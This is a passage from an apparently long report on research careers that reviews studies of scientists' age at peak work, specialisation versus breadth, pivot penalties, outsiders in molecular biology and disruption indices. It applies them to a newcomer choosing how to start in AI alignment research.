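Studies of laureates are also open to survivorship bias, since the scientists who are least innovative early on tend to stop publishing, according to Neuroscience News' *Scientists Hit Their Creative Peak Early in Their Careers*.

### The young physicists of the 1920s

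Physics laureates tended to do their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages in the early twentieth century, but the trend later reversed. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, dated the prize-winning work of 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. In physics, the share who had done that work by age 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923. The share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no similar peak.

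Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. At 23 he developed matrix mechanics, one of the foundations of quantum mechanics. Physicists were developing the theory at the time, and much of what their teachers knew had become less useful.

Jones and Weinberg found other signs that physicists needed less old knowledge. Future laureates in physics finished their doctorates younger during this period, and the most cited physics papers referred to unusually recent work compared with those in other sciences. This was partly because individual physicists changed what they cited over their careers, so the arrival of young physicists who cited recent work does not fully explain it.

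Another possible cause is that physics became more theoretical. Across the three sciences, theorists did their prize-winning work at an age about 4.4 years younger than empirical researchers, and theory's share of the physics prizes peaked in 1933. But the shift towards youth also appears among theorists and empirical researchers separately. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have found the cause, and they say the norms or size of the scientific community may have mattered.

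Mathematics is a useful contrast because it is highly theoretical and its old results stay true. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in one of these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors and the number of references in single-author papers. Each trend could have other causes. For example, competition for space in leading journals can delay a first paper, and search engines make it easier to find things to cite. Even so, newcomers to mathematics seem to have a lot to learn, although the work is abstract.

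Physics in the 1920s is an encouraging but loose comparison for newcomers to alignment. Physicists then had a short list of puzzles that existing theory could not explain, and they broadly agreed on what a solution would have to do. Heisenberg could neglect electromagnetism because he knew what he was trying to explain. Alignment researchers disagree about the puzzles themselves, so a newcomer knows less about what she can safely ignore. Even in physics, as Jones points out, Einstein and Dirac both made major contributions at 26 only after substantial training, and they built directly on existing work.

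### When discoveries replace old knowledge

Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of science, calls the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis "flimsy" from a historical perspective. One objection is that discoveries often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Medieval astronomers had to master an elaborate system of circles moving on circles to predict where the planets would be. Once astronomers accepted that the planets orbit the sun in ellipses, their students could skip most of that system.

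Jones allows for this, since depth can fall as well as rise in his model, and he suggests that a scientific revolution might simplify what people have to learn. The disagreement is about how often that happens. In the Nobel data, one of the three fields had one such episode in a century, and by the end of that century its laureates were doing their prize-winning work later in life than those in the other two. After many revolutions, students also still have to learn the old material. Physics students still begin with Newton's laws, which remain accurate enough for most purposes.

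Scientific revolutions most benefit the people who arrive after them. Copernicus, who started one, had to understand the old astronomy to know what his system needed to replace. A newcomer who skips the existing literature because she expects it to be obsolete soon assumes she can tell which parts will become obsolete, and that is difficult to judge without reading them.

Tools are a more reliable way to reduce how much a newcomer must know. The engineer can train a language model with a software library that other people wrote, on chips she could not design, without learning how either works. A field can therefore accumulate much knowledge while the amount a beginner needs grows slowly or even shrinks. This may be why the AI researcher Richard Ngo regards deep learning, the method behind today's language models, as a shallow field. Tools help most with running experiments, but she can't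 rely on a software library to judge whether an experiment's result would matter.

### How long to read in a shallow field and a deep one

Jones describes, in general terms, a trade-off in which training makes a researcher more productive but leaves less time for research. The following model is a simple case of that trade-off. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates.

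A newcomer has 24 months. She reads for *t* months and spends the rest on projects. Her productivity on those projects, as a share of what a fully informed researcher would achieve, is 1 − e^(−t/k). The number *k* measures the depth of the field in months. After *k* months of reading she works at 63% of full productivity, and after twice as long at 86%. Her total output, counted in months of fully informed work, is:

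(24 − t)(1 − e^(−t/k))

In a shallow field with k = 2, the best reading time *t* is about 4.7 months. She then works at 91% of full productivity for the remaining 19.3 months and produces 17.5 months' worth of work. In a deep field with k = 12, she should read for about 9.5 months. She then works at only 55% of full productivity and produces 7.9 months' worth.

The second field is six times as deep, but the best reading time only doubles, because each month of reading leaves one month less to apply what she learned. However deep the field, the best reading time never exceeds half the total time. Reading somewhat more or less than the best amount also makes little difference. In the shallow field, anywhere from three to seven months of reading gives more than 90% of the maximum output.

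So far we have assumed that the newcomer learns nothing from her projects, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that each month of project work teaches her some fraction of what a month of reading would, so her productivity keeps rising after she stops reading. The best length of time to spend reading is then shorter in both fields.

| What a month of projects teaches, compared with a month of reading | Best reading time, k = 2 | Best reading time, k = 12 |
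|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 months | 9.5 months |
| A quarter as much | 2.7 months | 7.5 months |
| Half as much | 1.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Just as much | 0 | 0 |

If projects teach as much as reading, there is no reason to read first, since projects also produce results. Much of the disagreement between readers and builders may be about how much of what a newcomer needs to know can be learned from projects. Projects probably teach skills such as debugging a training run well, but teach little about what other researchers have already tried. A newcomer could therefore be right to build first when learning the methods and to read first when choosing a question.

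The model treats every month of research as equally valuable if the researcher is equally well informed, but a week of reading might save her from spending six months on a question that someone has already answered. The model also assumes that reading never does harm, but reading might teach her to accept the field's mistakes, which may be one reason teams with many beginners have high disruption scores. Finally, the model covers only a single field, so it leaves out any outside idea, such as one from economics, that is unlikely to turn up but would be very valuable if it did.

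It also assumes that the amount of the field she tries to learn is fixed. Jones's inventors can narrow their expertise when a field is deep, so they need not start later there. The engineer could likewise lower her *k* by choosing a smaller question or working with someone who already knows the literature.

How long she should read before building depends heavily on how far ahead she looks. If she learns nothing from projects, she should read for 2.1 months of a six-month grant in the shallow field and 2.8 in the deep one. Over a ten-year career, those figures rise to about 8 and 26 months. A short grant therefore gives her a reason to start building sooner than she would if planning for her whole career.

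## When does breadth pay for an individual researcher?

A researcher planning a career must decide how many areas to work in, as well as how long to prepare. Specialists, who keep to one area, are hard to compare fairly with generalists, who work in several, because people choose which to become and because anyone who publishes a lot has more chances to publish in several areas. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to make a better comparison among mathematicians.

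### A flood of Soviet mathematics

Soviet mathematicians had made far greater advances in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others. Their government kept them from publishing abroad or working with foreign colleagues, so when these controls broke down around 1989, many of their results reached the rest of the world at once. A mathematician in Paris who worked on integral equations suddenly had much new material to learn and use, while a colleague in a subfield with little Soviet work had hardly any. Neither had chosen a subfield with this in mind, so comparing them is close to an experiment on how a field's pace affects the people in it.

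Teodoridis and colleagues followed non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They scored how widely each had published before the collapse, using the share of a person's papers in each of 33 subfields:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares)

A mathematician with all her papers in one subfield scores 0, and one who splits ten papers evenly between two subfields scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.29. Specialists were those who scored 0, and generalists were the top 10%, who scored above 0.29. Together, the two groups included 6,358 mathematicians. The results were similar for 2,038 pairs of specialists and generalists with matching publication records.

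The table shows how their output changed after 1989, counting each paper as one plus its later citations. "Fast" areas are those where Soviet work had the most to add.

| Comparison | Change after 1989 |
|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slow areas | −22% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, fast areas | +43% |
| Generalists in fast areas relative to generalists in slow areas | −37% |
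| Specialists in fast areas relative to specialists in slow areas | +16% |

Teodoridis and colleagues report an 83% gain for specialists in fast areas, but that gain is relative to slow areas, where specialists did 22% worse than generalists. In fast areas, specialists therefore did 43% better than generalists (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43). Much of that gap opened because generalists fell behind. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists understood the new results sooner and then attracted the best collaborators. In fast areas, specialists gained 18% more collaborators than specialists elsewhere, while generalists had 31% fewer than generalists elsewhere.

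The results also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. This makes it less likely that Soviet emigrants caused the pattern by competing for jobs.

The study has two limits that matter for newcomers. It included only researchers who had published at least four papers before the collapse, because anyone with one paper would automatically count as a "specialist". And a generalist could be someone who worked in two branches of pure mathematics, which is much narrower than reading economics and biology.

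### Is a young field a fast one?

Judged by how steeply Silva's count of safety papers rose, alignment is fast. If pace alone decided the matter, newcomers should specialise.

The Soviet results, however, were mostly theorems in established subfields, which a specialist could check and combine with what she already knew. New results in alignment seldom come with a replication, and some will turn out to be wrong or irrelevant. Teodoridis and colleagues also warn that specialists may lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, when a discovery undermines the methods they have mastered. In a field that disagrees about its central problems, smaller upheavals of this kind could happen every few years.

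Specialising probably helps a researcher most in the parts of alignment where people can build on earlier work. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models, for example, can reuse one another's tools and test one another's claims on the same models. Specialising in such a topic also takes little time while it is new. If researchers first described a problem two years ago, its specialists have at most two years' experience of it, and a newcomer can catch up with them in months.

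### Early focus, later range

The physicists who publish the most tend to keep to a few topics when young and range more widely later. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers if the papers shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. They calculated how often each physicist changed topic from one paper to the next.

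The most productive tenth of researchers changed topic less often than average for about the first 12 years, and more often after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper changed topic less often than average at every stage. Results were similar for a larger group of researchers with at least 20 papers each.

Early switching may result from trouble rather than cause it. Zeng and colleagues point out that a physicist may leave her first topic because it is dull or too difficult to produce anything in. The sample also excludes everyone who gave up early, whether they had kept to one topic or tried several.

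*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022) compared 29,197 biomedical researchers with themselves over time, measuring how concentrated each person's topics were in successive three-year periods. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation went with about 25% more citations per paper, and early in a career the figure could exceed 70%. A person's fixed talents can't explain changes within her own career, but a move to a better laboratory might make her both more focused and more cited.

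De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit is visibility. A newcomer whose papers all address the same small community becomes known to it sooner. That would help the engineer win her next grant, but it would not make her work more useful. Everyone in the main sample had published at least 100 papers, so it includes only people with successful careers.

### The cost of moving far

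In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. A reviewer of an earlier version questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, The Unjournal, 2025). The timing concern is serious because the highly novel papers that Wang and colleagues studied were also slow to gain citations.

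Established researchers who move to a new area leave behind expertise, a reputation and contacts, and Hill and colleagues found some evidence that this loss explains the penalty. Beginners have much less to lose, so in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) looked for a penalty among them, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university. In 38.5% of the applications, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree.

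After adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, they found that an average-sized change of subject was associated with a slightly lower chance of admission, about 14.2% instead of 15.0%. A drop of 0.06 points in an applicant's grade average, on a four-point scale, would have had the same effect. Students who changed subject and enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than that of students who had stayed in their subject.

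The students who changed subject published about as much as the others and received about as many citations. They also weren't reliably more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort, as we would expect if changing subject were risky but sometimes led to much greater success. These results are weaker than they look, partly because Xiang and colleagues matched students to publication records by name and counted the 28% without a match as having published nothing. Matching errors would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller. The university may also have admitted only the most promising of the students who wanted to change subject.

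Applicants may be able to avoid most of the admission penalty by getting a reference from someone who has published in the new field. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with such a reference, although this estimate was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance. If the estimate is right, the engineer has a practical reason to work with an alignment researcher before she applies for a position.

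De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that researchers who changed direction more between one three-year period and the next had more citations per paper afterwards, which seems to contradict the pivot penalty. They suggest that a sudden change hurts the first papers, but over several years a researcher can learn the new topic and benefit from having chosen a better one. Survivorship could also explain the result, because people who go on to publish 100 papers are likely to be those whose changes of direction worked.

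### Breadth looks better on some measures

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, examined almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations per paper. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, the loss of papers more than offset the gain in citations per paper.

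In *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023) used the titles and abstracts of computer science papers to make a map on which similar papers lie close together, then traced 180,339 scientists across it. Scientists whose papers covered a wider area had lower citation impact and no lasting increase in output. Their work was more disruptive, but this advantage levelled off as their range grew.

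The two studies measure different kinds of breadth. Leahey and colleagues looked at how many fields a scientist draws on, while Zhang and colleagues looked at how many topics she publishes on. A scientist who used methods from biology and statistics in ten papers on the same problem could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) scored depth and breadth separately, so one person could have both. They measured depth by how much a researcher had recently published in the subfield of the paper under study, and breadth by how far apart the topics of all her recent papers were. The outcome was one plus the paper's citations, adjusted for its field and year.

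In 959 cases, one standard deviation more depth was associated with an 8.2% higher citation outcome (95% interval 1.9% to 14.9%), and one standard deviation more breadth with a 1.8% higher one (−4.7% to 8.8%). Combining the two showed no clear extra benefit. This is good evidence that depth is associated with citations, but it doesn't show that depth is worth more than breadth, because the interval for breadth includes values as high as the estimate for depth. The link with depth was also weaker when Nee and colleagues looked only at whether papers reached the most cited tenth.

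The sample is small for effects of this size, and everyone in it had published at least three earlier works. Depth here means papers written, so reading can't increase it directly. A newcomer would gain depth by finishing successive projects in the same subfield, which is closer to building than to reading.

### Exploring first and focusing later

A researcher doesn't have to be equally broad throughout her career. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked at what people did just before and during a *hot streak*, a run of unusually high-impact work. They studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. For scientists, they identified topics in much the same way as Zeng and colleagues, and measured the spread of a person's papers over those topics with an entropy score:

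H = −(sum of p × log p) / log n

Here *p* is the share of papers on each topic and *n* is the number of papers. Six papers score 0 if they are all on one topic, about 0.61 if they are split evenly among three topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

Scientists' topics were more varied than expected before a hot streak and more concentrated during it. When exploration was followed by focus, a streak was 19.2% more likely than baseline to begin. It was less likely than baseline when scientists explored without then focusing, or focused without first exploring. The chemist John Fenn worked on many topics before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, a way of preparing large molecules for weighing that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

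Success may cause some of the focus, since a scientist who has just published an important result has good reason to follow it up with more papers on the same topic. The exploration beforehand is harder to explain this way. But exploring first is incomplete advice for a newcomer, because she is supposed to stop when she finds something good, and she may not recognise it at the time.

These findings can be consistent with the physicists' records, in which the most cited people rarely changed topic, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zeng and colleagues compared people with one another, whereas Liu and colleagues compared each person's actual career with versions in which the streak began at a random time. A physicist who changes topic less than her colleagues may still do most of her exploring just before her best work.

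The evidence is weakest for beginners. When a streak came at the very start of a career, Liu and colleagues could see that the scientist was focused during it, but they had no earlier papers to check for exploration. The exploration they could observe consisted of finished papers on different topics, which resemble a series of small projects more than a reading list. This gives some support to the short practice projects that Nanda recommends, provided that the newcomer then settles on one topic.

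### The very best and the nearly best

Research on elite performance makes a bolder case for early breadth. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adults at the top of their disciplines, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. Compared with those just below them, the very best had spent more of their early years practising other disciplines, had practised their own less, and had improved more slowly at first.

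The pattern reverses among young people and adults below the top level, where more practice in the discipline and faster early progress are associated with better performance. Güllich and colleagues accept both findings and conclude that what predicts early success differs from what separates the best adults from the rest.

A beginner can't work out her chances of success from a comparison made only among people who reached the elite. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people specialise early and 1,000 begin broadly. Of the early specialists, 100 reach the elite, and 5 of those become world-class. Of the broad starters, 40 reach the elite, and 4 of those become world-class. Broad starters then make up 44% of the world-class group and 27% of the elite just below it, so early breadth appears to help people become world-class, even though the early specialists were more likely to reach either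 level.

This kind of error, called Berkson's paradox, can arise whenever a study includes only people who have passed some test. It may not be the whole explanation here. Perhaps people with little early training in a discipline reach its elite only if they have exceptional talent, or perhaps early breadth really does help the few who get that far. We can't distinguish between these possibilities using data on the elite alone.

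Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why breadth might help. People who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better, may become better at learning, or may avoid risks such as burnout. The first applies most easily to research, since a newcomer who has tried both mathematical and experimental work has a better idea of which she does well. But all three concern early practice, which is quite different from a programmer reading biology for a month, and much of the evidence comes from young athletes.

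The review also reports that the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people. Early promise is still of some use as a guide, though. About 18% of junior athletes who compete internationally go on to do so as adults, which must be far above the rate for young athletes in general. Early success in alignment could likewise be an encouraging sign, even if most of the field's eventual leaders start slowly.

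### Reading widely and publishing widely

Most of these studies measure what people published or practised. If the engineer spent every Friday reading economics but published only on AI systems that game their rewards, most of the publication-based measures would count her as a specialist. De Rassenfosse and colleagues say that a researcher who works between disciplines can still be a specialist by their definition if she keeps to a small set of topics.

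Science as a whole may have moved in this direction. In a sample of 47,959 articles from six fields, Nee and colleagues found that the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower between 2010 and 2022, while the range of work they cited stayed about the same or grew slightly. Teams also grew by about 37%, so some of the breadth may have come from additional co-authors rather than from each person reading more widely. Still, the finding shows that a narrow paper can draw on a wide range of work, which is consistent with the success of papers that added a few unusual references to a conventional core.

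Suppose the engineer hopes to finish three papers in two years. She could write one on reward gaming, one on the internal workings of models and one on AI policy. The records of physicists and biomedical researchers suggest that this would be a poor start if she wants citations. She could instead write all three on reward gaming and borrow ideas from economics where they help. The evidence against publishing widely doesn't apply to this second plan, but it also doesn't show that studying economics would be worth her time.

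She might also try all three topics for a week or two each before choosing one. A later study of her publications would classify her as having specialised from the start.

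## Do outsiders and beginners make more than their share of breakthroughs?

Most studies of specialists and generalists follow people who already have a record in their field, but some famous discoveries came from newcomers. In the 1930s and 1940s, several physicists moved into biology and helped found molecular biology, which explains life through the structure and behaviour of molecules. Their success seems to suggest that newcomers don't need a field's literature.

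The physicists were *outsiders*, researchers whose earlier work is in a different field from the problem they are now working on. A *beginner* has not published before in any field. The engineer with the alignment grant is a beginner by this definition, although she knows a lot about software.

### Physicists in biology

Max Delbrück took a doctorate in theoretical physics and then worked with Niels Bohr, who suggested in a 1932 lecture that physics alone might not be enough to explain life. Delbrück began meeting biologists in Berlin, and in 1935 he published a paper on gene mutation with a geneticist and a radiation physicist. Two years later he went to the California Institute of Technology to study fruit-fly genetics, but he found the papers difficult and made little progress. Then he met Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was growing phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis taught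 him how to count them, and by 1939 they had published an experiment showing how phages multiply inside a bacterium and burst out together. In 1943 Delbrück and the microbiologist Salvador Luria showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through random mutation. Luria thought of the experiment and Delbrück worked out the statistics.

Francis Crick had a physics degree and had spent the war working on naval mines. He turned to biology in 1947, at 31, and did experiments on cells for about two years before joining a Cambridge group that studied proteins with X-rays. There he taught himself much of the theory of X-ray diffraction. In 1951 he and James Watson, a biologist whom Luria had trained, built a model of DNA. Rosalind Franklin, who was taking X-ray photographs of the molecule, quickly saw that the model was wrong. When they tried again in 1953, they relied on textbooks that showed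 the wrong structures for DNA's bases until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, corrected them.

Delbrück made it easier for others to follow him. In 1944 he persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven phages so they could compare results. From 1945, a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, taught newcomers the methods in a few weeks. Seymour Benzer, a physicist, took the course in 1948, worked in several phage laboratories, and later mapped the inside of a gene.

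These physicists all started experiments or models early and read what they needed for the problem, rather than first surveying biology as a whole. This resembles building quickly, but they had already spent years learning another science, and they worked beside biologists and chemists who taught them methods and caught their mistakes.

The ideas that physicists brought to biology often failed. Delbrück hoped that biology would reveal a paradox like those of quantum mechanics, but it never did. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow helped start a club of 20 scientists, including Richard Feynman and Edward Teller, to work out how DNA specifies proteins. Gamow and later Crick each proposed an ingenious code, and both codes were wrong. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, who did not belong to the club, identified the first word of the real code by experiment in 1961.

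Historians know about these failures because the people were famous. A physicist who spent two years on phages, published nothing and went back to physics would probably appear in no history of the subject. According to *Deep Reads*, a column of book recommendations, Delbrück told his students "Don't do fashionable science". There is no known count of how many people followed such advice and got nowhere, so the engineer can't use the successes to estimate how likely an outsider is to succeed.

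### Expeditions into distant fields

Larger studies can at least compare outsiders with insiders among published papers. Shi and Evans (2023) did this in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, using about 10 million biomedical papers, as well as physics papers and patents. They separated a paper's content (its subject keywords) from its context (the journals it cites).

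For each year, they trained a model on earlier papers to predict which keywords or journals would appear together. The model gives every journal a set of probabilities, one for each of many hidden themes, which add up to 1. It does the same for keywords. The surprise of a combination is then:

surprise = −log(sum over themes of the product of the items' probabilities)

Suppose there are only two themes. Journal A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, journal B has 0.8 and 0.2, and journal C has 0.1 and 0.9. For A with B, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which gives a surprise of 0.30. For A with C, the sum is 0.18, which gives a surprise of 1.71. This formula scores the whole set of journals at once, while the atypical-combination measure scores them two at a time.

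Surprising content and surprising context were almost unrelated. A paper describing a popular program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for surprising context but the 15th for surprising content. It drew on both computing and biology but reported no startling biological discovery.

Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper in the top 10% by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely. Nobel Prize-winning papers had very surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees belong to particular disciplines and undervalue work that crosses disciplinary boundaries.

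They then compared three ways in which a surprising background might enter a paper:

- **Career novelty** is high when an author has published in an unlikely set of journals.
- **Team novelty** is high when the co-authors' journals, taken together, form an unlikely set.
- **Expedition novelty** is high when the journals the authors have published in are far from the journal that published this paper.

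Hits became gradually more common as career or team novelty rose, but expedition novelty predicted them best. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and expedition papers were more likely to be hits even when their authors had ordinary careers and similar backgrounds. The pattern was stronger in physics, but expedition novelty made no significant difference for patents.

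This is more than a proportionate share. Shi and Evans sorted papers into 30 equal groups, so if the 3.5-fold hit rate describes the top group, 3.3% of papers produced about 12% of hits. Their earlier preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), goes further, stating that most of the breakthroughs it identifies came from researchers solving a distant field's problems, but a small group's high hit rate doesn't show that the group produced most of the breakthroughs.

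The expedition score may also be high for people who never left their subject. It is the average of 1 − (θ_i · θ_v), where θ_i and θ_v are the theme probabilities for one of the authors' earlier journals and for the new paper's journal. Suppose a model has four themes, and a biologist has published only in a journal that belongs entirely to one of them. If her next paper appears in a general journal spread evenly over all four, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, even if she is still studying the same cells. General journals such as *Nature* attract many citations anyway, so part of the apparent benefit of expeditions may come from publishing in them.

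This could help explain why the result seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, the loss of impact when researchers move far from their earlier work. Another possibility is that a scientist on an expedition often changes her audience more than her methods. A statistician who applies a familiar technique to a medical problem has less to learn than one who takes up medicine.

Shi and Evans could include only papers that journals had accepted, so failed expeditions are missing too. If 35% of published expedition papers become hits, compared with 10% of papers generally, an expedition is more likely to produce a hit only if it leads to publication at least 29% as often as an ordinary project (10/35). That may well be true for established scientists with good collaborators, but it is less certain for someone working alone in a field she has just entered.

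In *The Social Abduction of Science*, Duede and Evans (2021) suggest why outsiders would need insiders. Like Kaplan and Vakili, they think it takes an insider to notice that a result is strange, but add that an outsider may know a pattern from elsewhere that explains it. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, anyone could have seen his screen glow, but he realised the glow was a puzzle because he knew that shields should stop cathode rays and magnets should deflect them.

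### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may have good ideas for a field but stay away because an eminent scientist already dominates it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined a subfield as the articles most similar in subject to one of the scientist's recent papers, about 76 articles on average at the time of death. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

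After a scientist died, their former co-authors published an estimated 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published an estimated 8.6% more. As the table shows, the increase was largest for the most cited papers.

| Citation rank of papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
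| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The growth came mainly from scientists who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. They took up its central topics, but the additional papers cited no work from within it.

The stars had seldom blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist, because the increase was larger where the star had been more highly cited. The increase also seemed smaller in close-knit subfields, but the difference was not statistically significant.

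The timing of a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with the state of a subfield, so this is good evidence that a star's presence keeps some valuable work out. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are better researchers than insiders, because the outsiders chose which subfields to enter and presumably chose those where they had something to offer. Many also came from nearby subfields. The subfields are so small that a yeast biologist could count as an outsider by taking up a different question about yeast.

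The study offers little evidence about beginners. Azoulay and colleagues describe the entrants as outsiders but "not necessarily novice scientists", and scientists publishing for the first time wrote only 1.24% of the related articles. That figure probably misses some beginners, because the data identify authors only if they joined a US medical school's faculty or received federal health funding.

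### Outsiders in open contests

In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive, with prizes for solutions. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the solutions without knowing who had submitted them. The records included failures as well as successes. Of 14,659 people who opened a problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won.

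In a survey, 320 of the people who had submitted solutions rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 ("inside") to 7 ("outside"). Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people further from the problem were more likely to win, after adjusting for hours spent and other characteristics. They report that each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, but their standard error of 0.017 suggests that they mean 3.3 percentage points of probability. That would be a much larger effect, since only 12% of the sample had won.

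The evidence for this is thin. The sample included 39 winners, and winners were twice as likely as others to answer the survey. The result was barely significant at the 5% level, and was no longer significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams.

The successful outsiders were also knowledgeable. About 65% of the people surveyed had a PhD, and winners tended to list fewer scientific interests than others did, which suggests they specialised in something else. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others. Almost three-quarters of the winners had drawn on solutions that they or others had already developed. In these contests, an outsider typically won by recognising that an existing solution from one field would work in another.

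The choice of problems favoured outsiders. In most cases the companies' own scientists had failed to solve them, sometimes after years of work, so the obvious methods had already been tried. The companies had also stated exactly what a solution must achieve, which meant an outsider could succeed without knowing why the problem mattered or how it related to others. Some engineering problems in alignment are like this, such as making a monitoring program run faster without missing more violations. But outsiders have less of an advantage where researchers disagree about what counts as a solution.

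An experiment by Franke and colleagues, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting to LLMs*, somewhat supports the idea that distance from a field itself helps. Carpenters, roofers and inline skaters suggested improvements to safety equipment for their own activity and for the other two. Each group's ideas were more novel for the activities it didn't practise. Every group was an insider for one problem and an outsider for the others, so the result isn't simply due to one group being more creative. But these outsiders, too, had practical knowledge of a related problem.

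### Measuring disruption

A highly cited paper may open a new direction or improve on an old one, and citation counts alone don't distinguish between them. The disruption index, which runs from −1 to +1, is an attempt to do so using what later papers cite:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its sources.

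Suppose ten later papers cite only the work, five cite it together with its sources, and five cite only the sources. Then D = (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.25, so the work is mildly disruptive.

Now suppose the database has lost the paper's reference list. With no recorded references for later papers to cite, *j* and *k* are zero, and all 15 papers that cite the work count towards *i*. This error raises the score to 15/15 = 1, the highest possible. A short or incomplete list can also raise the score, though usually by less.

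The score also depends on how often a paper's sources are cited. If 985 other papers cite those sources without citing the paper itself, its score falls from 0.25 to 5/1,000 = 0.005, even though nothing about the 15 papers that cite it has changed. A paper that few people have noticed can therefore score highly if its sources are even more obscure.

Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), argued that missing reference lists explained a well-known finding that science has become less disruptive. A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), reports that the decline remains substantial after excluding papers with no recorded references, and that researchers have also found declines with measures that don't use citations. The reply may be right about the trend, but missing references could still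 distort a comparison between two groups of authors if one group's papers have less complete reference records.

### Are beginners more disruptive?

Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, used this index to compare teams with different shares of beginners in 29 million articles published between 1941 and 2020. They counted authors as beginners in the year of their first publication. Papers with a larger share of beginners tended to be more disruptive, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was positive in every decade and in all 19 disciplines they examined, including computer science (0.12).

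Papers with more beginners also cited less-popular work and more unusual combinations of journals, but their sources were no newer or older than those of other papers. Disruption was highest when everyone on the team was a beginner. When beginners worked with experienced authors, disruption was higher if those authors were early in their careers or had written disruptive papers before.

A correlation of 0.11 is small. The share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in papers' disruption rankings. If you picked two papers at random, the one with a higher share of beginners would be the more disruptive about 54 times in 100.

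Kamal and Baten also report perfect correlations of 1.0 for teams of most sizes, but these describe averages. A two-author paper can have zero, one or two beginners, so there are only three averages to compare. A correlation of 1.0 means that the average rises with each additional beginner, however small the increase.

Even this small correlation could come partly from how the index works. Beginners cite less popular papers, and fewer later papers cite those sources, which makes *k* smaller and raises positive scores. Kamal and Baten interpret the less popular sources as a sign that beginners explore neglected ideas, but a beginner might also cite an obscure paper because she doesn't know the standard one.

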